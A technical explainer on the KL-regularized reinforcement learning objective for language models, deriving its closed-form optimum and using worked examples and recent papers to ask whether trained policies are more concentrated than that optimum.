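# Why trained language model policies are more concentrated than the KL-regularized optimum

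## The KL-regularized objective, its optimum and how to tell when a policy overshoots it

Most large language models go through reinforcement learning after they have learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate examples of good answers. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The reward minus this penalty is the KL-regularized objective.

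This objective has a simple exact solution, which makes the starting model's high-scoring answers more probable and its low-scoring answers less probable, but removes none of them. Researchers often describe trained models as narrower than this solution, repeating a few answers where it would keep many. The solution accounts for some of this narrowing, but how much it accounts for, and how much comes from the algorithm meant to reach it, is an open question.

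### Policies, rewards and policy gradients

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A language model viewed as a probability distribution over answers is called a policy. The KL penalty measures how far the policy being trained has moved from a fixed policy called the reference model, which is usually a copy of the model from the start of reinforcement learning.

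Rewards come from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance against the known solution to a math problem, and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.

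Because text consists of discrete tokens, developers cannot simply differentiate the reward through the sampled answer. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, give this as the reason RLHF relies on general reinforcement learning algorithms. Most of these are policy-gradient methods. They sample answers from the current policy, score them, and change each answer's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better the answer (or a token in it) scored than the policy's average at that point. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves for single tokens that a sampled token becomes more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

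Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the best-known method of this family. Sampling from a large model takes a lot of compute, so PPO makes several parameter updates on each batch of answers. The later updates therefore use samples drawn before the policy changed. To limit this change, PPO tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and stops rewarding further movement away from 1 once the ratio leaves a set interval around 1. This is called ratio clipping. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping but uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt as its baseline. If six of eight answers pass the check, the average is 0.75, and before any rescaling each passing answer has an advantage of 0.25 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.75.

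Entropy measures how spread out a distribution p is. It is the average of −log p(y) over answers y drawn from p. A policy that always gives the same answer has entropy 0, and one that chooses evenly among three answers has entropy log 3, about 1.10 with natural logarithms. Studies of training runs mostly report entropy per token, which can change differently from the entropy of whole answers. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found RLVR models whose average token entropy had risen while the entropy of their final answers had fallen.

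The KL divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) ),

summed over all answers y. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. It is also not symmetric. The average runs over answers drawn from p, so an answer that p never gives adds nothing to the sum, however probable it is under q.

### The objective and its solution

For a single prompt, write π for the policy, ref for the reference model and r(y) for the reward of answer y. The objective is

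J(π) = E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π, ref),

where the expectation E runs over answers drawn from π. The KL coefficient β sets the exchange rate between reward and departure from the reference model, and a smaller β allows a stronger departure. (Wu and colleagues put the coefficient the other way up, so that a large β in their notation is a small one here.) In practice, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, developers have usually folded the penalty into the reward and run PPO on r(y) − β · log( π(y) / ref(y) ).

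The solution takes three steps. Put both terms under one average and pull out −β:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · [ log( π(y) / ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ].

Next, define a new distribution from the pieces that do not involve π:

opt(y) = ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ).

Z is a normalizing constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting opt into the bracket turns the objective into

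J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π, opt).

The term β · log Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL term is zero when π equals opt and positive otherwise. The unique maximizer is therefore opt, the KL-regularized optimum, which is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), normalized. Rafailov and colleagues give the full derivation and credit the result to earlier work, and Wachi and colleagues point out that it holds whatever the structure of the reward. It does require that π can be any distribution, but a neural network with shared parameters may not be able to represent opt for every prompt at once.

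Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A and B are correct and earn a reward of 1, C is wrong and earns 0, and β is 0.5. The factor exp(1/0.5) for a correct answer is about 7.39, so the unnormalized weights are 3.69, 2.22 and 0.2, which sum to Z = 6.11. The optimal probabilities are about 0.605 for A, 0.363 for B and 0.033 for C. C loses most of its probability, while A and B both gain and keep their 5 to 3 ratio from the reference model.

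Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence for each answer, and the optimum is the posterior. Training then amounts to variational inference, which searches a family of distributions for the member closest to a posterior that is too complex to use directly. They contrast this with training on reward alone, where β is zero. If a single answer has the highest reward, the best policy then gives it all the probability, and better exploration or a more accurate reward would not prevent this.

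Their distinction between two failures is more useful here. A developer can choose a bad target, because the reward does not express what people want, or can fail to approximate a good one. Narrowness can be divided the same way. A policy can be narrow because the optimum for its reward, reference model and β is narrow, or because training has produced something other than the optimum. Excess concentration is the second kind, the narrowness that the trained policy has and the optimum does not.

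### What full support does not promise

The exponential function is positive everywhere, so for every β above zero and every finite reward, the optimum gives positive probability to every answer that the reference model does. This means the optimum keeps the reference model's support.

This guarantee is weak, though. At β = 0.05 instead of 0.5, the optimum in the example gives answer C a probability of about 5 in 10 billion, so C is still in the support, but a million samples would almost certainly not contain it. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model's output layer gives every token positive probability, so formal support is nearly always complete, yet many correct answers remain "effectively invisible under finite sampling". If a policy succeeds with probability s on each try, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, which is close to zero when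 s is far below 1/n.

A good answer that is rare under the reference policy can also stay rare at the optimum. Add to the example a fourth answer, D, which is correct and has a reference probability of one in a million. At β = 0.5 the optimum raises it only to about 1.2 in a million, because A and B are scaled up by the same factor and normalization cancels most of D's gain. A thousand samples would miss D 99.9% of the time. This is a practical barrier for an algorithm that learns from samples. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves that a target distribution built from stored samples gives exactly zero probability to any good answer missing from those samples, however they are weighted.

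Some papers nonetheless infer a trained model's behaviour directly from the optimum's support. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) is a clear example. The paper trains two language models against each other. The Generator rewrites a correct step in a mathematical solution as a plausible wrong one, and a process reward model, which judges individual steps, tries to catch the error. The Generator earns 1 for an error that the process reward model misses, 0 for an error that it catches, and −1 if the rewritten step is still correct. A Generator that collapsed to repeating one successful trick would supply poor training data.

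In an appendix, Juneja and colleagues derive the same closed form, with τ in place of β, and show that the optimum has full support whenever the reference model does. They conclude in Corollary 1 that the Generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". The derivation is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because the derivation concerns the maximizer of an objective and the Generator is a network trained for a limited time with a variant of PPO. They acknowledge this gap in another context, noting in a footnote that the existence of an equilibrium among policies does not imply that gradient-based training will find it. The corollary also treats any positive probability as avoiding collapse, although they remark that the optimum concentrates near the highest-utility actions as τ approaches zero. It leaves out the entropy bonus in the actual game's utilities,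 too. Including the bonus would flatten the optimum but would not show where training ends up. In their ablation, removing entropy regularization lowered the average accuracy of the model that the judge assists from 85.2% to 80.9%. This is evidence that the term is useful, but accuracy does not measure how varied the Generator's errors were.

Milder versions of the inference are common. Rafailov and colleagues write that the KL constraint maintains diversity and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers, and Korbak and colleagues say that their Bayesian reading explains why KL-regularized training preserves the original model's diversity. Wachi and colleagues, who prove the same closed form, write that RLHF significantly reduces output diversity compared with supervised fine-tuning, which they describe as a recently identified problem. These statements are compatible if the optimum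 is itself narrow in the cases that matter, or if training misses it. Deciding between these explanations requires comparing the trained policy with the optimum.

### Four tests for excess concentration

The most common comparison is between the trained policy and the reference model, but it can't show by itself whether the policy overshoots the optimum. In the example, the reference model has an entropy of 1.03 and the optimum has an entropy of 0.78. A trained policy with an entropy of 0.78 would have about a quarter less entropy than the reference model, but it might still be the optimum. A drop in entropy is evidence of excess concentration only to the extent that it exceeds the drop from the reference model to the optimum.

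The table compares two hypothetical policies with the reference model and the optimum. The lopsided policy has shifted nearly all of B's probability to A. The steep policy treats A and B alike but has reduced C's probability far more than β = 0.5 warrants. Shortfall is the optimum's J minus the policy's J.

| Policy | A | B | C | Mean reward | Entropy | J | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
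| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 1.03 | 0.800 | 0.105 |
| Optimum | 0.605 | 0.363 | 0.033 | 0.967 | 0.78 | 0.905 | 0 |
| Lopsided | 0.900 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.970 | 0.39 | 0.785 | 0.120 |
| Steep | 0.624 | 0.374 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.67 | 0.892 | 0.013 |

**Equally rewarded answers keep their reference ratio**, because the closed form multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor. The odds of A to B are therefore 5 to 3 in the optimum for every β, and their probabilities approach 0.625 and 0.375 as β goes to zero. In the lopsided policy the odds are almost 13 to 1, which no choice of β can produce. Two wrong answers that both earn 0 should also keep their reference ratio.

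Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use this property as a null model for training. They study a small transformer on single-digit multiplication, where each prompt has only 100 possible answers, so they can compute the model's whole distribution exactly. Their verifier deliberately accepts certain wrong answers. At the optimum, the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones must match the reference model's on each prompt, so any drift in that share is a departure from the optimum. They add that the odds also stay fixed at every step of an idealized procedure that repeatedly multiplies each probability by a function of its reward. Stopping such a procedure early or late would not change the ratio of A to B.

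The comparison has to be made separately for each prompt. When Li and colleagues pooled the accepted answers of all prompts, the share of wrong ones changed by 0.057 even under the exact optimum, because training changes how much each prompt contributes to the pool. The correct ratio of A to B also depends on the precise objective. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) uses a variant whose optimum raises the reference probabilities to a power before reweighting them. With a power of 2, the correct ratio would be 25 to 9, and a policy with that ratio would not be overshooting.

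**The log-ratio to the reference model is linear in reward.** Exact ties are rare when a reward model gives every answer its own score. Taking logarithms of the closed form gives a version that needs none:

log( opt(y) / ref(y) ) = r(y)/β − log Z.

At the optimum, the log-ratios for one prompt must lie on a straight line with slope 1/β when plotted against reward. In the example they are 0.19 for A and B and −1.81 for C, a difference of 2 for one unit of reward, as β = 0.5 requires. The unknown Z only shifts the line up or down. Rafailov and colleagues use the same relation to infer reward from the policy in direct preference optimization (DPO), their method for training on preferences without a separate reward model. They treat β times the log-ratio as an implicit reward.

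This test detects overshoot that the ratio of A to B misses. The steep policy keeps the 5-to-3 ratio, but its slope is about 4.8, which would be right for a β near 0.21. Its excess is uniform, as if the penalty were weaker. In the lopsided policy, A and B have the same reward but log-ratios of 0.59 and −1.46, so no line fits. A steep line and scatter around a line suggest different causes, which entropy alone would not distinguish.

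**The shortfall in J equals β times the KL divergence from the optimum.** Since the optimum's own J is β · log Z, the last line of the derivation gives

J(opt) − J(π) = β · KL(π, opt).

Korbak and colleagues state this relation up to a constant. In the table, the lopsided policy earns slightly more reward than the optimum, but its J is lower than the untrained reference model's because its KL penalty is larger than its gain in reward over the reference. The training run would look successful from its reward curves alone.

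The shortfall measures how far a policy is from the optimum, but not whether it is too broad or too narrow. The reference model falls short by 0.105 because it is too broad, and the lopsided policy falls short by a similar amount because it is too narrow, so the shortfall should be reported with an entropy or a slope. Computing it also requires Z, a sum over all possible answers, which Rafailov and colleagues say takes a lot of computation to estimate. The test can therefore be used exactly only in small settings like the one Li and colleagues built. Comparing the J of two policies is easier because Z cancels.

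By the same identity, the objective can lose very little when an answer disappears. A policy that drops B and keeps A and C in their optimal proportion falls short of the optimum by only 0.225 at β = 0.5, and by less than 0.005 at β = 0.01. The loss is this small because KL is asymmetric and here averages over the policy's own answers. The unique optimum keeps B, but when β is small a policy without B scores almost as well, so an optimizer that drifts there has little gradient signal to bring it back. With no penalty, the optimum is no longer unique, because every split between A and B earns the full reward. Li and colleagues note that RLVR often runs with little or no KL term. It makes sense to compare those runs with the limit of the optimum as β goes to zero, which keeps the reference policy's odds among the best answers.

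**If rewards carry no information, the optimum is the reference model.** Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions have the same optimum if they differ only by a function of the prompt. A constant reward is therefore equivalent to a reward of zero, which makes the exponential factor 1 for every answer. A reward decided by a fresh coin toss each time has the same optimum, because every answer has the same expected reward. For any β above zero, training on such rewards should leave the policy unchanged. Random rewards are a convenient test because nobody has to compute Z or know what a good answer looks like, and researchers have run this test on real models. Sampling noise will move the policy somewhat in any finite run, but if repeated runs consistently end with lower entropy than the reference model, the objective cannot be the cause.

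## How concentrated the optimum itself can be

The closed form that Juneja and colleagues used to rule out collapse also supports the opposite conclusion. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that under common settings the optimum itself puts nearly all its probability on one group of good answers. Even a perfect optimizer would then return a narrow policy. In the version published in 2026, they write that the objective induces collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), by contrast, calls preserving the model's original distribution through a KL penalty the "obvious solution" to collapse.

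They call a distribution multimodal if every high-reward answer has a high probability, regardless of its probability under the reference model. A trained policy can fail to be multimodal in this sense without having lost any diversity, because the reference model may not be multimodal either.

### Reward gaps and β

Dividing the optimal probabilities of two answers cancels Z. Their odds therefore depend only on the reference model, the two rewards and β:

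log( opt(y₁) / opt(y₂) ) = log( ref(y₁) / ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers the same probability and one has a reward 0.1 higher. The optimal policy favors that answer by odds of exp(0.1/β), which is about 7 to 1 at β = 0.05 and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the odds exceed 10⁴³ to 1. For the odds to stay within 2 to 1 at that β, the rewards could differ by no more than about 0.0007.

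Small reward gaps can also concentrate the optimum on a small share of many good answers. Suppose the reference model spreads its probability equally over 1,000 answers, with rewards evenly spaced from 0.9 to 1. Its entropy is 6.9. At β = 0.01, the best 100 answers hold 63% of the optimum's probability, and its entropy is about 5.6. At β = 0.001, the best ten hold 63% and the entropy is about 3.3, which is less than half the reference model's entropy even though the optimizer has made no error.

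None of these values of β is small on its own, because only the ratio of reward to β matters. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Some runs also change β during training. According to the RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the first RLHF work on language models used a controller that raised β when the KL divergence exceeded a target and lowered it when the divergence fell below the target. In such runs the optimum changes with β, so anyone comparing a policy with the optimum has to state which β they used.

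When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which one is more likely under the optimum. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, a common answer earns a reward of 0.75 and an answer about 6.7 times rarer earns 1. The formula makes them equally likely when β equals the reward gap divided by the natural log of 6.7, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the more likely answer switched from the common one to the rarer one as β was lowered from 0.15 to 0.10. The odds stay within 3 to 1 either way only for β between about 0.08 and 0.31, and at β = 0.01 they are about 11 billion to 1 in favor of the rarer answer. A developer who uses one β for thousands of prompts can't expect the optimum to be balanced on every prompt.

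This part of the argument is strong for graded rewards, especially those from learned reward models, which give almost every answer its own score.

### Equal rewards

A checker that returns only 1 or 0 gives two correct answers the same reward, so the optimum keeps their reference odds at every β, as it did for A and B. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where one correct answer was about 15 times as likely as the other both before and after training. They stress that the imbalance comes from the objective, whose optimum preserves it, and not from poor exploration.

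They count this as a form of collapse, and it is one by their absolute standard. But it can't explain why training would make correct answers less varied, because the optimum has the same entropy among correct answers as the reference model.

The optimum reduces total entropy when it moves probability away from a varied set of wrong answers. A math problem usually has one correct final answer, so at small β the optimum puts nearly all its probability on that answer, even if many solutions reach it. The fall in final-answer entropy that Wu and colleagues measured therefore doesn't by itself show excess concentration. To find any excess, a researcher would have to compare different correct solutions to the same problem.

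Repeated sampling gives another check. With a 0-or-1 reward, the optimum multiplies the odds of success on each prompt by exp(1/β), which is greater than 1. So on every prompt that the reference model solves sometimes but not always, the optimum has a higher chance of at least one success in k tries (pass@k), for every k. If a trained policy, given many tries, solves fewer of its training problems than the reference model, it has missed the optimum on those problems.

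### Why forward KL need not help

Researchers call the usual penalty, KL(π, ref), reverse KL and often describe it as mode-seeking, meaning that it makes the policy settle on one peak of a distribution. Forward KL, KL(ref, π), averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's and becomes infinite if the policy gives any of them zero probability. It therefore has a reputation for making the policy cover every peak, and several methods replace reverse KL with forward KL in the hope of more diversity.

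GX-Chen and colleagues trace this reputation to cases where the policy cannot represent the target distribution. A single bell curve fitted to two peaks can only cover one peak or stretch over both, and the direction of the KL determines which it does. When they fitted a flexible distribution with a separate probability for each outcome, both directions recovered both peaks. They regard large models as closer to the flexible case.

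Replacing the penalty also changes the optimum. For the objective E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(ref, π), GX-Chen and colleagues derive

fwd(y) = β · ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) ),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Two answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they again keep their reference odds. Forward KL does nothing for a rare correct answer whose reward equals that of a common one.

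It does make a difference when the rewards are unequal, because the reward enters through a fraction instead of an exponential. The table gives the odds between two answers that each have a reference probability of 0.5, with rewards of 1 and 0.9.

| β | Optimum with reverse KL | Optimum with forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | more than 10⁴³ to 1 | 200 to 1 |

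Both columns become more lopsided as β falls, which supports the claim that weak regularization concentrates both optima. The forward-KL optimum is far less concentrated, though. At β = 0.001, a few hundred samples from it would still have a fair chance of containing the second answer.

Minimizing the forward KL from the exponential optimum to the policy differs from training with a forward-KL penalty because it keeps that optimum as the target. *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (2016) uses such a target, the exponentiated payoff distribution, to connect maximum-likelihood training with reinforcement learning. In principle, one would sample answers from the optimum and train the policy to imitate them. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that sampling from the optimum is intractable, and that methods that filter for high-reward answers and then imitate them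 can be seen as approximations. They also prove that the gradient of the forward-KL-penalized objective is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target.

Some experiments do favor changing the divergence. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) reports that its method, DPH-RL, improved success rates for both one try and k tries on math and on generating database queries. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes GRPO's loss of diversity to reverse KL, on the grounds that it reinforces the first high-reward solution that training finds. This explanation is about how the policy changes during training, while GX-Chen and colleagues describe the optimum, so both could be right. DPH-RL computes its penalty on samples from the initial policy, which keeps supplying a gradient for answers that the current policy no longer produces. This could preserve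 diversity even if the optima under the two divergences were equally narrow.

*SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to remove the KL penalty, anneal it or replace it with another divergence. It concludes that these changes can improve success over many tries but often destabilize training and lead to reward hacking or worse single-try accuracy. Some GRPO code in effect regularizes with forward KL, so the direction of the penalty in a real run may not be what its developers intended.

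### MARA, a reward that asks for a spread

If the optimum is too narrow, a developer can change the reward until the optimum is broad. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch, MARA picks out the answers whose reward reaches a threshold and selects the one that the reference model finds most probable as the anchor, z. Answers below the threshold keep their reward. Every answer y at or above it receives

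r(z) + β · [ log ref(z) − log ref(y) ].

The second term is a bonus that is larger for answers that are rarer under the reference model. Substituting this reward into the closed form cancels ref(y) and gives every good answer the same weight, ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β).

In the earlier example, the reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A and B are correct, and β is 0.5. A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. B's reward rises by only about 0.26, to 1.26, and would rise less at a smaller β. The new optimum gives A and B about 0.487 each and C about 0.026, whereas the original optimum gave them 0.605, 0.363 and 0.033.

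Among good answers, MARA replaces the pull toward the reference model with an entropy bonus. Subtracting the usual KL penalty, β · log( π(y) / ref(y) ), from MARA's reward for a good answer y leaves r(z) + β · log ref(z) − β · log π(y). The ref(y) terms cancel, and the last term discourages answers that the current policy already gives often. At the optimum, an odd string that passes the threshold is as probable as a natural one, so the reward and threshold must exclude unnatural answers that the reference model would have kept rare. MARA also cannot add a bonus to an answer that never appears in a batch.

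In their simulations, ordinary training heavily favored the answers that the reference model already produced, whatever the β or direction of KL, while MARA gave all the high-reward regions equal probability. On the project page, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) also report tests on language models, for tasks with and without verifiable answers, and on a chemical language model that designs molecules. When no fixed reward threshold is available, MARA can use an upper percentile of the batch's rewards instead. They report that MARA increased diversity without reducing quality, and that it improved results with either direction of KL where the unmodified objective failed.

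These results are evidence that trained policies change when the target changes, but they do not show what narrowed the policies trained without MARA. A bonus for rare good answers would also counteract an optimizer's drift toward common ones, so MARA could work even if the original optimum did not cause the narrowing.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a different target from MARA's uniform one. It divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, to make probability proportional to reward. Outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0.9 would then have target odds of 10 to 9.

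### The optimum for success in k tries

Another way to change the target is to reward a set of answers together. If the goal is for at least one of k answers to be correct, a policy gains little from making an answer that is already likely to be correct almost certain to be. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) derives the optimum for this objective. The paper uses "sharpening" to mean training that concentrates probability on solutions the model could already produce readily.

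Let s be the policy's chance of success in one try on a given prompt. With a 0-or-1 reward, the objective for that prompt is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ − β · KL(π, ref).

A small increase in s raises the first part by k(1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹ times that increase. This factor is k when s is near 0 and approaches 0 as s approaches 1 (for k above 1). Matrenok and colleagues show that the optimum has the familiar form, ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β_eff ), normalized, but with a β that depends on the prompt:

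β_eff = β / ( k(1 − s*)ᵏ⁻¹ ).

Here s* is the success probability at the optimum itself. To find it, they write q for the reference model's success probability and solve

k(1 − s*)ᵏ⁻¹ = β · [ log( s*/(1 − s*) ) − log( q/(1 − q) ) ].

As s* increases, the left side falls and the right side rises, so the equation has exactly one solution between 0 and 1. The table gives it for β = 0.1.

| Reference success q | Optimum, k = 1 | Optimum, k = 2 | Optimum, k = 4 |
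|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | above 0.9999 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | above 0.9999 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

At k = 4, the effective β is about 0.39 for the hardest of these prompts and about 28 for the easiest, whose success probability barely changes. Training on single answers with these values of β has the same optimum as training on pass@4. Keeping β fixed and multiplying each prompt's reward by k(1 − s*)ᵏ⁻¹ also gives this optimum.

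The prompt-dependent β changes the balance between correct and incorrect answers, but any two correct solutions keep their reference odds for every k. A pass@k optimum is broader because it leaves more probability on wrong answers, and it doesn't make a rare proof more common relative to the usual one. MARA does change the odds between correct solutions.

For graded rewards, the corresponding objective is max@k, the expected best reward among k answers. Its optimum replaces each reward r with k times the integral of F(u)ᵏ⁻¹ for u up to r, where F(u) is the optimal policy's probability of scoring at most u. A gain in reward therefore counts for less when the other k − 1 answers would probably exceed it. This can almost remove the effect of a reward gap. For two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards of 1 and 0.9, the ordinary optimum at β = 0.01 has odds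 of 22,000 to 1. For max@4 the odds are about 2.5 to 1, because at those odds four answers include the better one more than 99% of the time.

### KAPPO and the distance to the target

Matrenok and colleagues used the equivalence to build KAPPO, a training method that adapts existing single-answer algorithms to pass@k or max@k. Before training, KAPPO samples 30 reference answers per prompt, estimates q from them and computes the multiplier or the prompt-dependent β. For graded rewards, it estimates how an answer ranks against the reference answers and optimizes a transformation of that rank.

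They trained OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT and Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH problem set and tested them on AIME 2026, a harder competition held after the release of both models. With ordinary training, the gain over the starting model shrank as they allowed more tries. Training with k of 2 or 4 usually gave lower accuracy than ordinary training on a single try but higher accuracy with more tries. The pattern held for A*PO, a regression method that needs one new answer per prompt, and for DPO with k = 2. It also held for Qwen3-4B on hard programming problems, where the reward was the fraction of tests passed. On those problems, the starting model caught up with the ordinarily trained one with enough tries.

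The most direct test of the equivalence compares KAPPO with PKPO, an existing method that samples several answers per prompt to optimize pass@k directly. On the hardest MATH validation problems, the two methods' pass@k differed by less than half a percentage point at the k used in training, for both models and both values of k. KAPPO generated 128,000 answers during training, while PKPO generated 256,000 for k = 2 and 512,000 for k = 4. This is good evidence that pass@k training doesn't need groups of answers.

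The evidence that k gives fine control over sharpening is weaker. On the same validation problems, raising k from 2 to 4 with A*PO lowered Qwen3-4B's success rate at every number of tries, from 57.27% to 57.22% with one try and from 89.43% to 88.29% with sixteen. For OLMo, the same change lowered the success rate by 0.88 points with one try and raised it by 0.23 points with sixteen.

The theory of the optimum does not explain the improvement at many tries, either. The ordinary optimum nearly always has a higher chance of success per try than the pass@4 optimum, so it also does better in four tries, though its KL divergence is larger. At β = 0.1, the order reverses only for prompts that the reference model solves less than about once in 37,000 tries. Matrenok and colleagues searched values of β between 0.00025 and 0.001 with A*PO on math, and at those values the order would reverse for practically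 no prompt. If training reached these optima on the test problems, ordinary training would match or beat pass@k training at any number of tries, but they found that pass@k training did better at many tries.

A more plausible explanation is that training is limited and all prompts share the same parameters. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that a model can raise its success rate from 0.9 to 1 more easily than from near 0 to 0.1, although both gains add equally to the ordinary objective. Larger multipliers on hard prompts redirect training effort that would otherwise go to easy ones. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation by analyzing gradients. For a single prompt, the pass@k gradient is the single-try gradient multiplied by a nonnegative weight, so the two never conflict. They can conflict only when averaged over prompts, and then training for pass@k can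 reduce single-try success.

Some of the gains also come from GRPO runs, which had no KL penalty, so the closed form does not apply to them. GRPO also divides advantages by their standard deviation within each group, which would cancel the multiplier for a 0-or-1 reward. Matrenok and colleagues propose applying the multiplier after that division and describe the result as an empirical extension.

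The trained policies were far from their targets. For k = 2 and β = 0.001, the optimum succeeds in a single try more than 99% of the time on any problem that the reference model solves at least once in a million tries. The OLMo policy trained with k = 2 succeeded in 65.34% of single tries on the hardest validation problems. Those problems were not in the training set, so some of the shortfall may be a failure to generalize. But the pass@k curves moved in the intended direction despite this gap, so a shift toward a new target is not evidence that the policy has reached it.

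Researchers can measure how far a trained model remains from its target when the target is simple enough to specify in full. *MaD-RL* (2026) trains models toward uniform and peaked target distributions and reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target, a symmetric measure that is zero for a perfect match and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. For the same peaked target on the CodeContests programming set, the average divergence after 1,200 steps varied by a factor of about 100, from 0.0022 to 0.2178, depending on how the reward scored and weighted the mismatch.

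## Direct comparisons of trained policies with the optimum

The normalizing constant Z makes it harder to compare a trained policy with the KL-regularized optimum than with a simple target distribution. The rest of the optimum's formula, ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ), is easy to compute for any one answer, but a researcher also needs an estimate of Z and a way to draw answers from the optimum. Several methods provide one or both without training a policy.

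### Estimating Z and sampling the optimum

A researcher can measure the KL divergence between a trained policy and the optimum in either direction:

KL(π, opt) = E[ log( π(y)/ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ] + log Z, with answers drawn from π,

KL(opt, π) = E[ log( ref(y)/π(y) ) + r(y)/β ] − log Z, with answers drawn from opt.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) uses both KL(π, opt) and KL(opt, π), with a β that is the inverse of the one here. KL(π, opt) requires only samples from the trained policy and a value for log Z, and it equals the shortfall in J divided by β. KL(opt, π) also requires samples from the optimum, but it is much more sensitive to good answers that the policy has nearly stopped giving. In the running example with answers A, B and C at β = 0.5, a policy that gives B a probability of one in a million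 and keeps A and C in their optimal proportion has a KL(π, opt) of only 0.45 but a KL(opt, π) of about 4.4. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose KL(opt, π) for diagnosing PPO policies that have dropped good answers.

Importance weighting is the simplest way to estimate Z, the reference model's average of exp(r(y)/β). A researcher samples K answers from the reference model, gives each the weight exp(r(y)/β), and averages the weights. Picking one of the K answers with probability proportional to its weight then gives an approximate sample from the optimum.

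The estimate is correct on average but can be badly wrong in a single run. Suppose one reference answer in 10,000 earns a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and β is 0.1. The true Z is 3.2, and the optimum gives the rare answer 69% of the probability. A batch of 256 reference samples misses that answer 97% of the time, and the estimate of Z is then exactly 1, as if the optimum were the reference model. If the answer appears once, the estimate is about 87. Sampling from a distribution closer to the optimum reduces this problem, provided the weights correct for the change.

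With a 0-or-1 reward, Z = 1 − q + q · exp(1/β), where q is the reference model's probability of success, so an estimate of q is enough to estimate Z. Exact sampling from the optimum is also simple with rejection sampling, which draws answers from the reference model, keeps every correct one, and keeps each wrong one with probability exp(−1/β). In the running example, it keeps about 83% of its draws. For graded rewards, it requires an upper bound on the reward, and it discards nearly all draws when β is small and high rewards are rare.

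Markov chain sampling requires neither Z nor the bound. The sampler keeps a current answer y and draws a new answer y′ from the reference model. It always moves to y′ if y′ scores at least as high as y, and otherwise moves with probability exp( (r(y′) − r(y))/β ). Z cancels because the acceptance probability depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities under the optimum. In the long run, the chain visits each answer as often as the optimum would produce it. But when β is small, the chain can stay on one high-reward answer for thousands of proposals, and a short chain would then make the optimum look narrower than it is.

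**Sequential Monte Carlo** (SMC) evaluates answers before they are complete. It keeps K partial answers, extends each by a token, weights them by how promising they are, and resamples, copying some and dropping others. The weights come from a twist function, which estimates the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference model's possible completions of a partial answer. Suppose the reference model samples two first tokens with equal probability, and 60% of its completions succeed after the first token but only 10% after the second. At β = 0.5, the ideal twists are 4.83 and 1.64, so the optimal policy samples the first token 75% of the time.

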